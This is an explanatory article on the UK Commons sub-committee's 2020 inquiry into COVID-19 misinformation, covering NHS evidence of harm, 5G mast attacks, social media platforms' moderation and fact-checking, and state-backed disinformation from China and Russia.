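# The Commons Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation and its 2020 report on COVID-19 misinformation

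## The sub-committee, its inquiry and the harm it reported

The DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation was a group of eleven MPs in the UK House of Commons. Julian Knight, a Conservative, chaired it. From March 2020 it examined false and harmful material online and the government's planned law to address it. Its first inquiry began as COVID-19 patients were filling British hospitals, and dealt with false claims about the disease, including that 5G phone masts caused it, that gargling salt water prevented it and that doctors were killing patients who had it. In its report, *Misinformation in the COVID-19 Infodemic*, published on 21 July 2020, the MPs blamed social media companies for failing to contain such claims and urged ministers to regulate without further delay.

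A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that monitors one government department. The sub-committee was set up by the committee for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Such committees can summon witnesses and documents, publish the evidence they gather and make recommendations, but they cannot pass a law, fine a company or order a platform to delete a post. Their influence comes from publicity and from the convention that the government answers each report within two months.

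### Origins and members

In April 2019 the DCMS committee, chaired by Damian Collins, created a Sub-Committee on Disinformation to continue its work on "fake news". The committee had spent about 18 months on the subject, mostly in connection with elections. In a debate that month, which Parallel Parliament's *Sub-Committee on Disinformation* (2019) reproduces, Collins called the new body an "institutional home" for a problem that no single inquiry with a narrow remit could cover. He already counted anti-vaccine stories as part of that problem. Knight welcomed the plan and asked that the body be long-standing, but it lasted about seven months, until the general election of December 2019. Knight then succeeded Collins as chair of the DCMS committee, which nominated a new Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation on 10 March 2020.

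According to UK Parliament's *Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-committee on Online Harms and Disinformation attendance*, the first members were six Conservatives (Knight, Steve Brine, Philip Davies, Damian Green, Damian Hinds and Giles Watling), four Labour MPs (Kevin Brennan, Clive Efford, Julie Elliott and Jo Stevens) and John Nicolson of the Scottish National Party. Alex Davies-Jones replaced Stevens in May 2020, and Heather Wheeler replaced Philip Davies in November. The Conservatives therefore had a majority of one on the sub-committee, which went on to press the government's ministers fairly hard.

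The sub-committee later examined the draft Online Safety Bill, the subject of the *Online Safety Report* (2022). It then examined whose information the public trusts, which led to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Trusted voices*, published on 12 April 2024. The sub-committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved at the end of May.

### The White Paper and the vocabulary

Much of the questioning in 2020 assumed some knowledge of the Online Harms White Paper, which DCMS and the Home Office had published in April 2019. It proposed legislation that would give internet companies a statutory duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to protect their users from harm, and an independent regulator would enforce it. Wiggin's *DCMS Select Committee publishes Government's Response to its final report on Disinformation* explains that the government had also accepted the DCMS committee's case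 for codes of practice and substantial fines. Computer Weekly reported that in February 2020 ministers proposed making Ofcom the regulator, as it already regulated broadcasting and telecoms, but there was still no bill by the spring.

The White Paper listed disinformation among harms "with a less clear definition", separately from plainly illegal material such as terrorist propaganda. Most false health claims fall into the less clearly defined group. Thomas Knowles, a paramedic, told the MPs in June that anyone can say something untrue about paracetamol on Facebook without committing a crime, as long as it is not a formal advertisement. People in the debate called such material "legal but harmful".

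The World Health Organisation had warned in February 2020 of a "massive infodemic". The House of Commons' *We are facing a global crisis of widespread unverified information* (2020), a public summary of the report, explains the term as an overabundance of information, both accurate and false, that keeps people from finding reliable guidance. In the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 30 April, Claire Wardle of First Draft News, a non-profit organisation that studied online falsehoods, told the MPs how disinformation differs from misinformation. Disinformation comes from people who knowingly create something false and spread it to cause harm, whereas people who forward misinformation do not realise it is false and think they are helping.

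The same message can be both disinformation and misinformation. Early in the pandemic, many people received a WhatsApp list of "10 tips" about coronavirus, with advice such as gargling salt or holding one's breath for ten seconds. Wardle classed the original as disinformation and saw some evidence that early versions came from China. The unchanged list became misinformation when people passed it on to their families, thinking a salt gargle could do no harm. Wardle could not say for certain where the list came from, so calling the first version disinformation meant guessing what its unknown author believed.

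### From March to October 2020

On 11 March, the day after the sub-committee was formed, Knight wrote to the culture secretary to ask how the government was responding to false claims about the virus. Dowden (2020) replied on 27 March. UK Parliament's *Online Harms and Disinformation* (2020) dates the inquiry from 25 March. On the inquiry's UK Parliament page, the sub-committee asked the public for examples that the MPs could put to ministers and companies.

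The first panel at the 30 April hearing was Wardle, Philip Howard, director of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Stacie Hoffmann, a policy consultant at Oxford Information Labs. The second was UK policy staff from Google, Facebook and Twitter, whose answers irritated the MPs. Knight wrote to all three companies on 4 May, received replies dated 11 and 14 May, and sent further questions on 18 and 19 May. He then recalled the companies, saying in the DCMS Committee's *Twitter, Facebook and Google recalled to Parliament* that he had "no alternative", and asked this time for senior executives who knew the policies and could answer for them.

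On 4 June, after hearing from two NHS clinicians, the MPs questioned Leslie Miller, a vice-president at YouTube; Derek Slater, Google's global director of information policy; Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of product policy and counterterrorism; and Nick Pickles, Twitter's director of public policy strategy. Google and Facebook sent more answers later in June. The report came out on 21 July, and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the government's response on 14 October, about three weeks after the two-month deadline.

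### What NHS staff described

The clinicians supplied most of the inquiry's evidence that false claims were hurting people. Dr Megan Emma Smith, a consultant anaesthetist at the Royal Free in London, treated COVID-19 patients late in the illness. She said in the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation's *Oral evidence* (2020) of 4 June that in many cases this was too late. All the patients she had seen needed intubation (a tube into the windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for them), and many needed it within an hour of arriving. Some had been afraid of hospital. Others had believed posts that described the illness as little more than a bad cold, or had tried home remedies first.

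There is no reason to doubt what she saw, but hospitals call an anaesthetist to patients who need intubating, so the severity of her cases does not by itself show much about why they came late. People also had other reasons to stay away, since the virus did spread in hospitals and the government was telling everyone to stay at home. Brine, a former health minister, suggested that television reports of missing protective equipment had frightened his constituents, although their local trust had never run out. Smith agreed that traditional media bore some responsibility. The fact-checking charity Full Fact wrote in its submission that mainstream journalists had reported some harmful false claims as fact.

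One of Knowles's cases shows how the causes combined. He worked for NHS 111, the health service's telephone advice line, and described the call in *Written evidence submitted by frontline healthcare professionals* (2020). A woman rang with symptoms that made him strongly suspect a heart attack, but she refused to accept an ambulance, go to hospital or speak to a doctor. Her GP had given her sound advice to shield because of her other conditions, but she had read on Facebook that this meant she would definitely die if she caught the virus in hospital. The false claim exaggerated a real risk, and Knowles could not talk her out of it.

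He had also spoken to callers who had stopped taking blood pressure tablets or long-term painkillers, and a pharmacy technician reported much the same in the written evidence. The scare came partly from a respectable source. France's health minister warned against anti-inflammatories on 14 March 2020, as AAP's *Ibuprofen and COVID-19 'link' infects social media* recounts. Two days later a Facebook post asserting that the virus "thrives on ibuprofen" was circulating, and it was eventually shared more than 15,000 times. According to Full Fact's *That 'medical alert' about severe Covid-19 cases in Cork due to anti-inflammatories*, NHS advice at the time was that there was no strong evidence against ibuprofen, but that people should take paracetamol for symptoms if they could and not stop taking anything a doctor had prescribed. This was a little awkward to summarise, and someone could easily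 have missed the last part. A government-funded study, CSRI's *Rumours About the Efficacy of Ibuprofen Vs Paracetamol in Treating COVID-19 Symptoms* (2020), held that the rumours caused paracetamol shortages across the UK. They may have contributed, but shoppers were stripping shelves of many products that month, and the NHS was recommending paracetamol.

The rumours in British Asian communities were worse. Siema Iqbal, a GP, wrote about anonymous WhatsApp messages, seemingly from patients' relatives, alleging that hospitals left people to die or gave them lethal injections. Some of her patients refused to go to hospital, and families of people already there were convinced that doctors meant them harm. Smith gave the MPs a very similar account, from a fellow member of the campaign group EveryDoctor, about Asian and Pakistani communities in the north-west of England. The two accounts are so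 alike that they may not be independent.

Knight asked both witnesses whether they could quantify any of this, and neither could. Knowles said that he had such conversations several times a week, and several times a day at the peak, and that colleagues responded quickly when he asked around. He acknowledged that although calls to 111 had risen sharply, he could not separate the demand due to misinformation from the demand due to the disease.

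The written evidence came from a "select group" of clinicians, many of whom had signed an open letter coordinated by the campaign group Avaaz. The letter had 2,257 signatures and made two demands of the platforms. People who sign such a letter are likely to be those who have seen the problem. Several of the contributors worked in the United States. The submission also contained bad information. One New York doctor cited a *Lancet* study of 96,000 patients as a trial that had shown hydroxychloroquine to raise the risk of death. The study was an analysis of hospital records, not a trial, and the *Lancet* retracted it on 4 June, the day of the hearing, because its authors could no longer vouch for the data. Proper trials soon confirmed that the drug did not help, so the doctor was right on the main point, but in June 2020 even people fighting misinformation could not always tell which evidence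 was reliable.

### Did anyone drink disinfectant?

On 23 April 2020 President Trump speculated publicly about disinfectant as a treatment. According to the House of Commons summary of the report, some people "ingested harmful chemicals such as disinfectant", but the witnesses were much less sure. On 30 April Green remarked that the world's media had not found anyone who had done so because of the president's remarks, and Howard replied that he knew of no one either. Nicolson objected that *The Hill*, a Washington news outlet, had reported two cases in Georgia. Five weeks later Knight asked Smith whether she had seen patients who had followed the advice, and she said no.

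The most likely source for the claim is the clinicians' written evidence. Duncan Maru, a physician in Queens, New York, wrote that colleagues had treated patients who consumed disinfectant after reading online that it was a cure. He was reporting second-hand, from outside the UK, and didn't give the number of patients.

In May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention questioned 502 adults online, and about 4% said that they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (2023), by Leib Litman and colleagues, reports an attempt to replicate that result. They found that every report of swallowing a cleaning product came from a careless or inattentive respondent. A few real poisonings may well have happened, but the MPs had little ground for treating them as an established pattern. A better example was available from POST, Parliament's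 own science office, which pointed to reports from Iran of more than 300 deaths among people who drank methanol after false claims that it treated the virus.

### Masts, engineers and hate crime

The evidence on 5G is firmer because companies record attacks on their property. BT told the inquiry of 30 separate attempts to sabotage digital infrastructure between 23 March and 23 April 2020. EE, its mobile network, counted 70 incidents involving staff and subcontractors, including threats to kill and vehicles driven straight at workers. Silicon UK's *Coronavirus* quotes BT's chief executive, who wrote that spring that arsonists had damaged or destroyed 33 masts across all operators and that 39 engineers had suffered verbal or physical assault. The trade association Mobile UK later told the DCMS committee that the false link between 5G and COVID-19, fuelled by retweets and endorsements, led to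 the arson attacks and the intimidation of engineers.

The conspiracy theory cannot explain every arson attack, because attacks on 5G masts began before the pandemic, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. But the timing suggests a connection. Wardle's organisation had watched the 5G story "bubbling along" since January, until celebrities in Britain and America took it up in early April, and the arson surged at about the same time. Most of the sites did not carry 5G, but this is weak evidence of another motive, since people who believe that a phone mast spreads a virus are unlikely to be careful about which mast they burn. Of all the harms in the report, the arson is the act most directly linked to a false claim.

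Hate crime is harder to assess. The summary cites UK police statistics showing a 20% increase in anti-Asian offences, with more than 260 recorded since lockdown began, and links them to a belief that "Asians carry the virus". That quotation comes from the clinicians' evidence, in which Meenakshi Bewtra of the University of Pennsylvania described how people had shouted at a colleague in shops and patients had refused to let her treat them. The summary therefore uses an American anecdote to explain British police figures. It also doesn't say what period the 20% increase is measured against. A rise in abuse is believable, and some of it surely drew on false stories. But the virus did first appear in China, so people looking for someone to blame could have turned on Asians without believing any misinformation.

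### Measuring the effect on behaviour

An Ofcom survey of more than 2,000 people, which POST summarises, found that 46% had come across false or misleading information about the virus in the first week of lockdown, and that two-thirds of those saw it at least once a day. Howard conceded at the start of his evidence, however, that nobody really knew how many people believed what they read. A study from King's College London found that people who believed COVID-19 conspiracy theories, such as the one about 5G, were more likely to neglect the guidance on social distancing. This is a correlation, and something else could explain it, for instance a distrust of government that leads people both to believe the theory and to neglect the guidance.

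Separating the two requires deciding at random who sees the false claims. Sahil Loomba and colleagues did this in September 2020, in a trial they published the following year as *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA*. In each country, about 3,000 people looked at false posts about COVID-19 vaccines and about 1,000 looked at factual ones. Among those who had said beforehand that they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered that intention by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, relative to the factual posts. This is good evidence that misinformation can change minds about health, and by an amount that would matter across a population. However, the trial tested only a single sitting, and it measured what people said they would do about vaccines that no British or American regulator had yet approved.

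## Platform moderation: the MPs' charges and the companies' defence

The MPs put much of the blame for these harms on the way social media companies make money. Facebook, Google and Twitter sold advertising, and people saw more adverts the longer they stayed on the sites, so a conspiracy theory that held their attention was good for revenue. Linklaters' *How has Big Tech’s response to the COVID-19 “infodemic” impacted online harms* quotes the MPs' argument in the report that these financial incentives often conflict with the need to tackle online harms. The MPs also said that the companies had inadequate rules, enforced them unevenly and relied too heavily on artificial intelligence to find offending posts.

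At the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation on 30 April, Damian Hinds told Richard Earley, Facebook's UK public policy manager, that the company had no commercial motive to reduce false news, because its novelty made it travel further and faster. His point about how false news spreads had support in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), for which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Earley disputed the claim about motive but agreed that Facebook ranked posts partly by how likely people were to engage with them. In June, Monika Bickert of Facebook argued that the company's long-term interest lay in a site where people didn't get scammed.

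Documents leaked in 2021 gave some support to both sides. The Wall Street Journal reported that in the spring of 2020 Facebook had weakened one part of its ranking formula for civic and health posts, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if that meant losing much engagement. So Facebook would give up some engagement during a health emergency, but the conflict Hinds described was real, and the company's own staff had measured it.

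Some of the platforms' rules were inadequate. When the conspiracy theorist David Icke linked 5G to the virus in a YouTube livestream in early April, he broke no YouTube policy. In other cases a company had an adequate rule but failed to apply it. Steve Brine searched Facebook for "5G" during the April hearing and found a 26-day-old post from his own constituency, whose author was looking for local masts to "take them out". Facebook already banned incitement to such attacks, and since 12 April it had also been removing claims that 5G caused the virus. John Nicolson gave an example unrelated to COVID-19. Facebook had told the Board of Deputies of British Jews that a comment urging people to bomb the Board broke none of the site's standards, a decision Bickert called an error.

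According to the House of Commons summary, the companies seemed to acknowledge that their policies were not fit for purpose. Its example is Facebook's admission that enforcement was imperfect. Bickert had admitted mistakes in applying the rules, which is a smaller concession than saying the rules themselves were unfit.

### What the companies removed, and what they left up

The companies' best argument was that they should not decide what is true. A firm that deleted whatever its staff believed to be false would have enormous power over public debate, and during a new epidemic it would often be wrong. Hinds himself accepted that a platform could not realistically be the ultimate arbiter of truth. The companies therefore deleted claims that could injure someone who believed them, made many other doubtful claims harder to find or added context, and showed official health advice to as many people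 as possible. The NHS witnesses wanted something similar. Thomas Knowles, the paramedic, would have removed dangerous claims and flagged those that were only wrong. He thought Elon Musk's tweet calling chloroquine worth considering might count as opinion, whereas calling it a cure would be plainly false.

Facebook relied on outside fact-checkers, which in the UK were Full Fact, FactCheckNI and Reuters. When one of them rated a post false, Facebook showed it lower in people's feeds, covered it with a warning that linked to the fact-check, and notified those who had already shared it. In Facebook's follow-up letter of 14 May 2020, Earley wrote that the company had put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content in April, based on around 7,500 articles by fact-checkers. That is an average of more than 6,000 warnings per article, which only software could apply. After consulting health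 authorities, Facebook deleted claims that it thought could cause imminent physical harm, including claims that the disease did not exist, that it was no worse than a cold, or that some group was immune.

Leslie Miller of YouTube summed up the company's approach as "raise, remove, reduce and reward". YouTube raised authoritative sources, for instance by showing panels of NHS information, which had been viewed over 40 million times in the UK. It removed videos that broke its rules, reduced recommendations of "borderline" videos that came close to breaking them, and let creators who met its standards earn advertising money.

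From 11 May, Twitter could attach a link to a tweet about COVID-19, leading to a selection of tweets by journalists, experts and official bodies. Nick Pickles of Twitter told the DCMS Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation on 4 June that it had already done so several thousand times. When a verified public figure with more than 100,000 followers broke its rules, Twitter could leave the tweet up behind a notice and block replies and retweets, on the grounds that the public had an interest in seeing it. Twitter had just done this to a tweet by President Trump, but it made the owner of another account, which copied Trump's tweets word for word, delete the same tweet. Nicolson thought this indefensible, but Pickles said the system was working as intended.

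Treating a president's posts differently makes sense in principle, because voters have a reason to know what a president says. Twitter's use of labels was harder to defend. Damian Green asked why it had not labelled Trump's claims about hydroxychloroquine. Pickles replied that the medical evidence was complicated and that Twitter was starting with the most widely seen tweets, but Trump's were among the most widely seen in the world. SCL's *DCMS House of Commons Committee calls for new Online Harms Regulator now* (2020) records the MPs' finding that labelling of high-profile accounts was inconsistent.

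WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, could do none of this because encryption prevents the company from reading messages, so it limited forwarding instead. Once a message had passed through a chain of five people, the next person could forward it to only one chat at a time, down from five. Facebook said that this cut the forwarding of such messages by 70%. Claire Wardle of First Draft News approved, because pausing before sharing gives people time to think. The limit required no one to judge what was true, so the 70% includes jokes, prayers and sound advice, and nobody could tell how much false material was in it. Earley's letter added that these messages had only ever been a very small share of WhatsApp's traffic.

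### What the machines missed

Alina Dimofte of Google told the MPs that automated systems had detected 90% of the COVID-19 misinformation videos that YouTube removed. The figure covers only removed videos, so it doesn't show what share of all false videos YouTube found. If people uploaded 1,000 false videos and YouTube removed 100, of which machines found 90 and users reported ten, the figure would be 90% even though 900 videos were still up. Dimofte's other figure was more useful: 85% of the removed videos had fewer than 100 views, so YouTube was catching many of them early, although this also leaves out the videos it missed.

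Derek Slater of Google conceded that machines are poor at judging context. The same words may be incitement in one video and part of a news report in another, so he called human review essential. But the companies had fewer human reviewers that spring. The MPs asked Facebook whether it had as many staff moderating content as before social distancing, and Earley replied in writing that it did not. In March the company had sent home its content reviewers, who made up about half of the 35,000 people working on safety and security. By May most could work remotely. Facebook had given the most sensitive cases to full-time employees and relied more on automatic detection for the rest.

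YouTube made a similar change. By its own figures, it removed over 11 million videos between April and June 2020, about twice the usual number. Creators appealed against more than 300,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of those videos, compared with a quarter in the previous three months. The MPs were right about the limits of AI moderation, but in this case the automated systems removed too much. YouTube had chosen to accept more mistaken removals while its reviewers were away, and with offices closed it is hard to see a much better choice.

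### What YouTube recommended

Yvette Cooper, who chaired the Home Affairs Committee and joined the June hearing as a guest, had tested YouTube's recommendations. She searched for David Icke, returned to her homepage, and found an anti-vaccination video third or fourth among the recommendations, though she had not searched for anything about vaccines. In a similar test some weeks earlier, a video about sickness from 5G towers had appeared at the top of the page. She said it felt like Groundhog Day, as she had raised the problem with the company in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

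Miller replied that borderline content made up less than 1% of the time people spent watching recommended videos. She and Cooper could both be right, because the figure is an average over everyone who uses YouTube, most of whom never search for Icke. If one viewer in a hundred spent half of their recommended viewing on borderline videos and the other 99 watched none, the overall share would be 0.5%, assuming they all watched for the same length of time, but the problem would be severe for that one viewer. Hinds suggested that this happens because the software offers people what others with similar habits went on to watch. The figure also counted only time spent watching, so a video that Cooper saw on her homepage and ignored would add nothing to it.

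Even 1% of recommended viewing on YouTube would be about seven million hours a day, based on the company's statements that people watched a billion hours a day (in 2017) and that recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing (in 2018). But Cooper's two searches cannot show how often this happened to other people. YouTube did not give the figure that would have settled the matter, which is the share of borderline videos among those recommended to people who had just looked for a conspiracy theorist.

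In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of more than 1,000 Americans. A small group who already held resentful views did most of the viewing of alternative and extremist channels, and YouTube seldom recommended these channels to people who did not follow them. The study dealt with political extremism, so it is only indirect evidence about vaccines, but it is consistent with the idea that a tiny average can hide heavy viewing by a few people.

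### Who saw a correction?

Hinds asked Earley several times what proportion of the people who see a falsehood on Facebook later see it corrected. Earley answered that 95% of people did not click through to a post when Facebook covered it with a warning. That figure excludes the people Hinds was asking about, who saw the post before the fact-checkers had finished. Bickert acknowledged in June that fact-checkers never got to some of the stories Facebook sent them.

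Knight put the question in writing on 4 May, specifying people who had "seen (not just engaged with)" the content. Earley replied that Facebook had no such figure. It notified people who had shared a post that was later rated false. If it had deleted a post as harmful, it also messaged anyone who had reacted to it, commented on it or shared it in the previous seven days, with a link to the World Health Organisation's list of debunked myths. It did not notify people who had only read the post, because it did not want to draw their attention to a claim they might have scrolled past. On 30 April, Stacie Hoffmann of Oxford Information Labs had suggested that Facebook could identify readers by how long they lingered on a post, which it already measured. Hinds put this suggestion to Bickert in June. Knight's letter of 18 May called the company's answers on its corrective tools inadequate.

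The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Facebook did not say how often people open posts without a warning. If 10% of people would normally open a post and 5% open it once it carries a label, the label has halved the number. Press Gazette later carried a Facebook statement making a much stronger claim, that labels on 167 million COVID-19 posts between March and October 2020 had produced a "95% drop-off in click-through". A 95% drop from 10% would leave only 0.5% opening the post.

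Pickles also urged caution because corrections can make matters worse. He cited research in Brazil, almost certainly *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks* (2020) by John Carey and colleagues. The researchers showed Brazilians corrections of myths about the Zika virus, using material from the World Health Organisation. The corrections failed to reduce belief in the myths and made people less accurate about other facts concerning Zika. Pickles did not mention that corrections about yellow fever, which Brazilians knew better, worked rather better. His warning was reasonable because COVID-19 was new in 2020, as Zika had been, but it supported testing corrections more than withholding them.

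### The Icke livestream and the adverts

About 65,000 people watched the Icke interview when London Real, an online channel, streamed it on YouTube. The BBC reported that YouTube knew what was in the broadcast while it was running. Dimofte correctly explained that the interview broke no rule at the time and that YouTube changed its policy quickly afterwards, but people were already burning masts by then.

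YouTube's Super Chat feature lets viewers pay to make their comments stand out during a livestream, and YouTube and the channel share the money. Dimofte said that YouTube had given its revenue from the broadcast, including from Super Chat, to charity. Clive Efford asked whether London Real had kept its own share, and she said she would have to check. Knight asked again in the DCMS Committee's *Follow-up questions from our session on the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020). On 19 May he wrote to Google that he was still concerned that creators could make money from misinformation through Super Chat. The sums may have been small, but a channel that keeps its share after YouTube deletes the video has an incentive to broadcast more misinformation.

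YouTube closed Icke's own channel at the beginning of May. Other channels could still show him if they followed the rules, and on 1 May Press Gazette photographed an advert for the UN Refugee Agency beside a London Real clip in which he appeared to suggest that Iran's relations with America and Israel explained its outbreak. The agency did not know its advert was there. Nicolson told Miller that Icke must be earning money from such appearances, but offered no evidence beyond common sense.

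Others thought the companies had gone too far. The Rutherford Institute, an American civil liberties group, complained to Bickert in *Ickonic Enterprises / Facebook Censorship* (2020) that Icke's removal from one platform after another had muzzled him. "Muzzled" is too strong, because Icke could still publish on his own website. But when several very large companies ban the same person within weeks, he has few places left to reach an audience of that size, and this would matter a good deal if they ever banned the wrong person.

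The advertising problem extended beyond YouTube, because Google also places adverts on other websites and shares the revenue with their owners. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit group, examined 50 sites carrying coronavirus conspiracy theories in March 2020 and found Google adverts on nearly 90% of them. According to Press Gazette's *Google inadvertently funding coronavirus conspiracy websites*, Amazon served 20% of the sites and Xandr, another advertising firm, 18%. Philip Davies told Dimofte that Google was funding nearly 90% of coronavirus conspiracy sites, a broader claim than a sample of 50 supports. Google had criticised the group's earlier work for failing to define disinformation properly, and an advert on a page does not prove that the site's owner was paid.

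Dimofte assured the MPs that Google's adverts did not run on any site promoting medical misinformation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate replied in *Research* that it had found a network of fake news sites still earning money through Google. Kevin Brennan read some of the names to Slater on 4 June, including ZeroHedge and GreatGameIndia. Slater did not know the examples and asked to see them. Google may well have removed adverts from thousands of pages, as Dimofte said, but her assurance was too sweeping.

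### Counting what stayed up

The figures that embarrassed Twitter came from *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020), by Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford. They studied 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March 2020. They found that 59% of the Twitter posts in this sample were still up without a warning label, compared with 27% on YouTube and 24% on Facebook.

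Katy Minshall, Twitter's head of UK public policy, objected that 225 was a small sample and that Twitter had broadened its rules only on 18 March, near the end of the period. Her point about timing is fair, but the sample size matters less than she implied. Even if only 50 of the posts had been on Twitter, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, and Twitter would still look much worse than Facebook. A more serious weakness is that fact-checkers choose what to check, and Facebook paid many of them to check posts on Facebook, so it was likely to hear about its own cases first.

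The same researchers found that politicians, celebrities and other prominent people accounted for 20% of the claims but 69% of the engagement. This makes Twitter's leniency towards public figures look more harmful, and suggests that labelling a few hundred accounts consistently might have had a large effect.

Avaaz, the campaign group behind the clinicians' open letter, had studied 104 pieces of false content on Facebook and estimated that people had viewed them 117 million times. Brennan quoted its description of Facebook as the "epicentre of coronavirus misinformation". Avaaz had picked claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, so its study cannot show how common false posts were. It had to estimate the views because Facebook did not publish them. Earley told the MPs that he had no statistics to set against Avaaz's.

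This lack of data was a problem throughout the inquiry. Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute said that the best data researchers had was months old, and Wardle pointed out that no archive existed of what the companies had taken down. Twitter was the most open of the three, and the day before the April hearing it announced a live feed of COVID-19 tweets for researchers. It may have attracted more criticism than its rivals partly because outsiders could see more of it. Some of the numbers the companies supplied were unreliable. Earley told the MPs that WhatsApp banned millions of fake accounts a day, but two weeks later he wrote that the figure was over two million a month.

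### Labels and fact-checks since 2020

The MPs said that warning labels had "fallen short", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Ministers urged to appoint online fake news regulator to tackle coronavirus infodemic*. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), however, Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28% on average and willingness to share them by 25%. The effects were smaller, but still present, among people who distrusted fact-checkers most.

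Full fact-checks seem to work too. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). False beliefs fell in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Pickles worried that corrections could backfire, but that now looks like an exception. Wardle worried that people might trust anything without a label, and *The implied truth effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, found a small effect of this kind. These were mostly survey experiments, in which everyone assigned a warning sees it in time. On Facebook, many people had read the post before anyone checked it, so Hinds's question still matters.

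Fact-checkers and health authorities can also be wrong or overconfident. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped. UnHerd (2021), whose article about the virus's origins Facebook had labelled with a warning, took the reversal as an admission that the company had wrongly censored millions of posts. UnHerd cited the 50 million labels of April 2020, but those covered every kind of COVID-19 claim, and most had nothing to do with laboratories. Still, Facebook had treated an open question as settled, despite its own argument that it should not be an arbiter of truth.

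By 2026 the companies had abandoned much of what they had described to the MPs. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, a month after Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X. In 2023 it ended the free access to data that Minshall had been proud of. YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and in September 2025 it said creators banned under them could apply to return. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and stop demoting posts that fact-checkers there had rated false. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with notes written by users, as on X, where a note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation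 and Technology Committee recommended that platforms demote misinformation identified by fact-checkers, which Facebook had told MPs in 2020 it was already doing.

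## State-backed disinformation and the government's response to it

Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Sub-Committee on 30 April that misinformation about the virus was reaching a billion social media accounts. He said that much of it came from state-run agencies and almost all of it was in English. When Damian Hinds pressed him for proportions, Howard guessed that China and Russia each produced about two-fifths of international disinformation about COVID-19, and that other states produced the rest, often for their own citizens or their neighbours. He estimated that China and Russia each produced perhaps a quarter of disinformation across all subjects.

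Both sets of figures are guesses, which Howard introduced with "I would guess" in the UK Parliament transcript. Hinds had asked him to leave domestic propaganda aside, so four-fifths of international disinformation could still be a small part of what people in Britain saw. Howard thought that Britain also had a significant domestic supply, from far-right extremists and white supremacists whose material sometimes entered mainstream conversation.

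An EU assessment from the same period, *INTERNAL Coronavirus 3rd Information Environment*, named official and state-backed sources in Russia and, "to a lesser extent", China.

### Different styles and motives

Howard said that most of the state-backed content came from the Chinese and Russian states' international broadcasters, CGTN and Russia Today (RT), which publish openly under their own names. He also described covert accounts. China, he said, set up tens of thousands of fake users, but anyone who looked could see that they were a month old and had no real people behind them. Russian accounts tended to have long histories and were much harder for ordinary users to spot. They would tweet about sport and soap operas for a while, then turn to politics or health.

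China and Russia also had different motives. Howard thought that China mainly wanted to save face, by stopping people from calling COVID-19 the Wuhan virus and from noticing how the authorities had suppressed early medical research. An EU report quoted in commonspace.eu's *COVID-19 Disinformation* supports his view of China. It describes a coordinated effort, including by Chinese sources, to deflect blame for the outbreak and publicise aid to other countries. Howard thought that Russia wanted to weaken trust in elections and public life, and he expected stories before the 2020 American election claiming that it had been cancelled because of COVID-19.

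Damian Green asked whether China ran these operations from inside the country. Howard replied that state employees produced the stories, but sympathetic people abroad, including some students, passed them on. He said he could not easily tell a state's agents from its supporters.

### What the MPs concluded

The MPs found that Russia, China and Iran had spread false news and malicious content about the pandemic, as had Daesh (the Islamic State group) and the far right in Britain and America. The House of Commons summary attributes to all of them the single aim of degrading trust in public institutions, leaders and health officials. That wording comes from Howard, but he was describing the general themes of the material. When Steve Brine asked about motives, Howard distinguished China's from Russia's. He offered to discuss Iran too, but no one asked him to. Neither he nor Claire Wardle of First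 Draft News mentioned Daesh at the hearing, so the evidence about it must have come from elsewhere.

Wardle put less weight on foreign states. Asked how much disinformation came from malicious foreign actors, she agreed that states were involved but also described a huge increase in scams, including sales of elderberry supplements and of testing kits falsely described as officially approved. Above all, she was seeing more people than ever share falsehoods and conspiracy theories because they were frightened. They would tell their families that something probably wasn't true but that they were passing it on just in case. Most of it was technically crude, such as an old photograph presented as new, and she saw no reason for anyone to pay for a deepfake when a WhatsApp voice note worked as well.

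Monika Bickert of Facebook gave evidence consistent with this in June, when she told the MPs that financially motivated scams were a big reason for creating fake accounts. If Wardle was right, most of the problem would remain even if a government blocked every Russian and Chinese account.

She also argued that the United States was among the states pushing narratives that suited them. The summary's list includes no Western government, but in 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts from the spring of 2020 to discredit Chinese medical aid, and later China's Sinovac vaccine, in the Philippines.

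### How many people saw it, and did it persuade them?

During the inquiry, Howard and Julian Knight used the billion figure for different claims. Howard had applied it to misinformation about the virus in general. Knight told Twitter on 4 June that Chinese media alone were reaching something like a billion accounts every week in English, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He credited the Oxford Internet Institute, which may have given him a newer figure.

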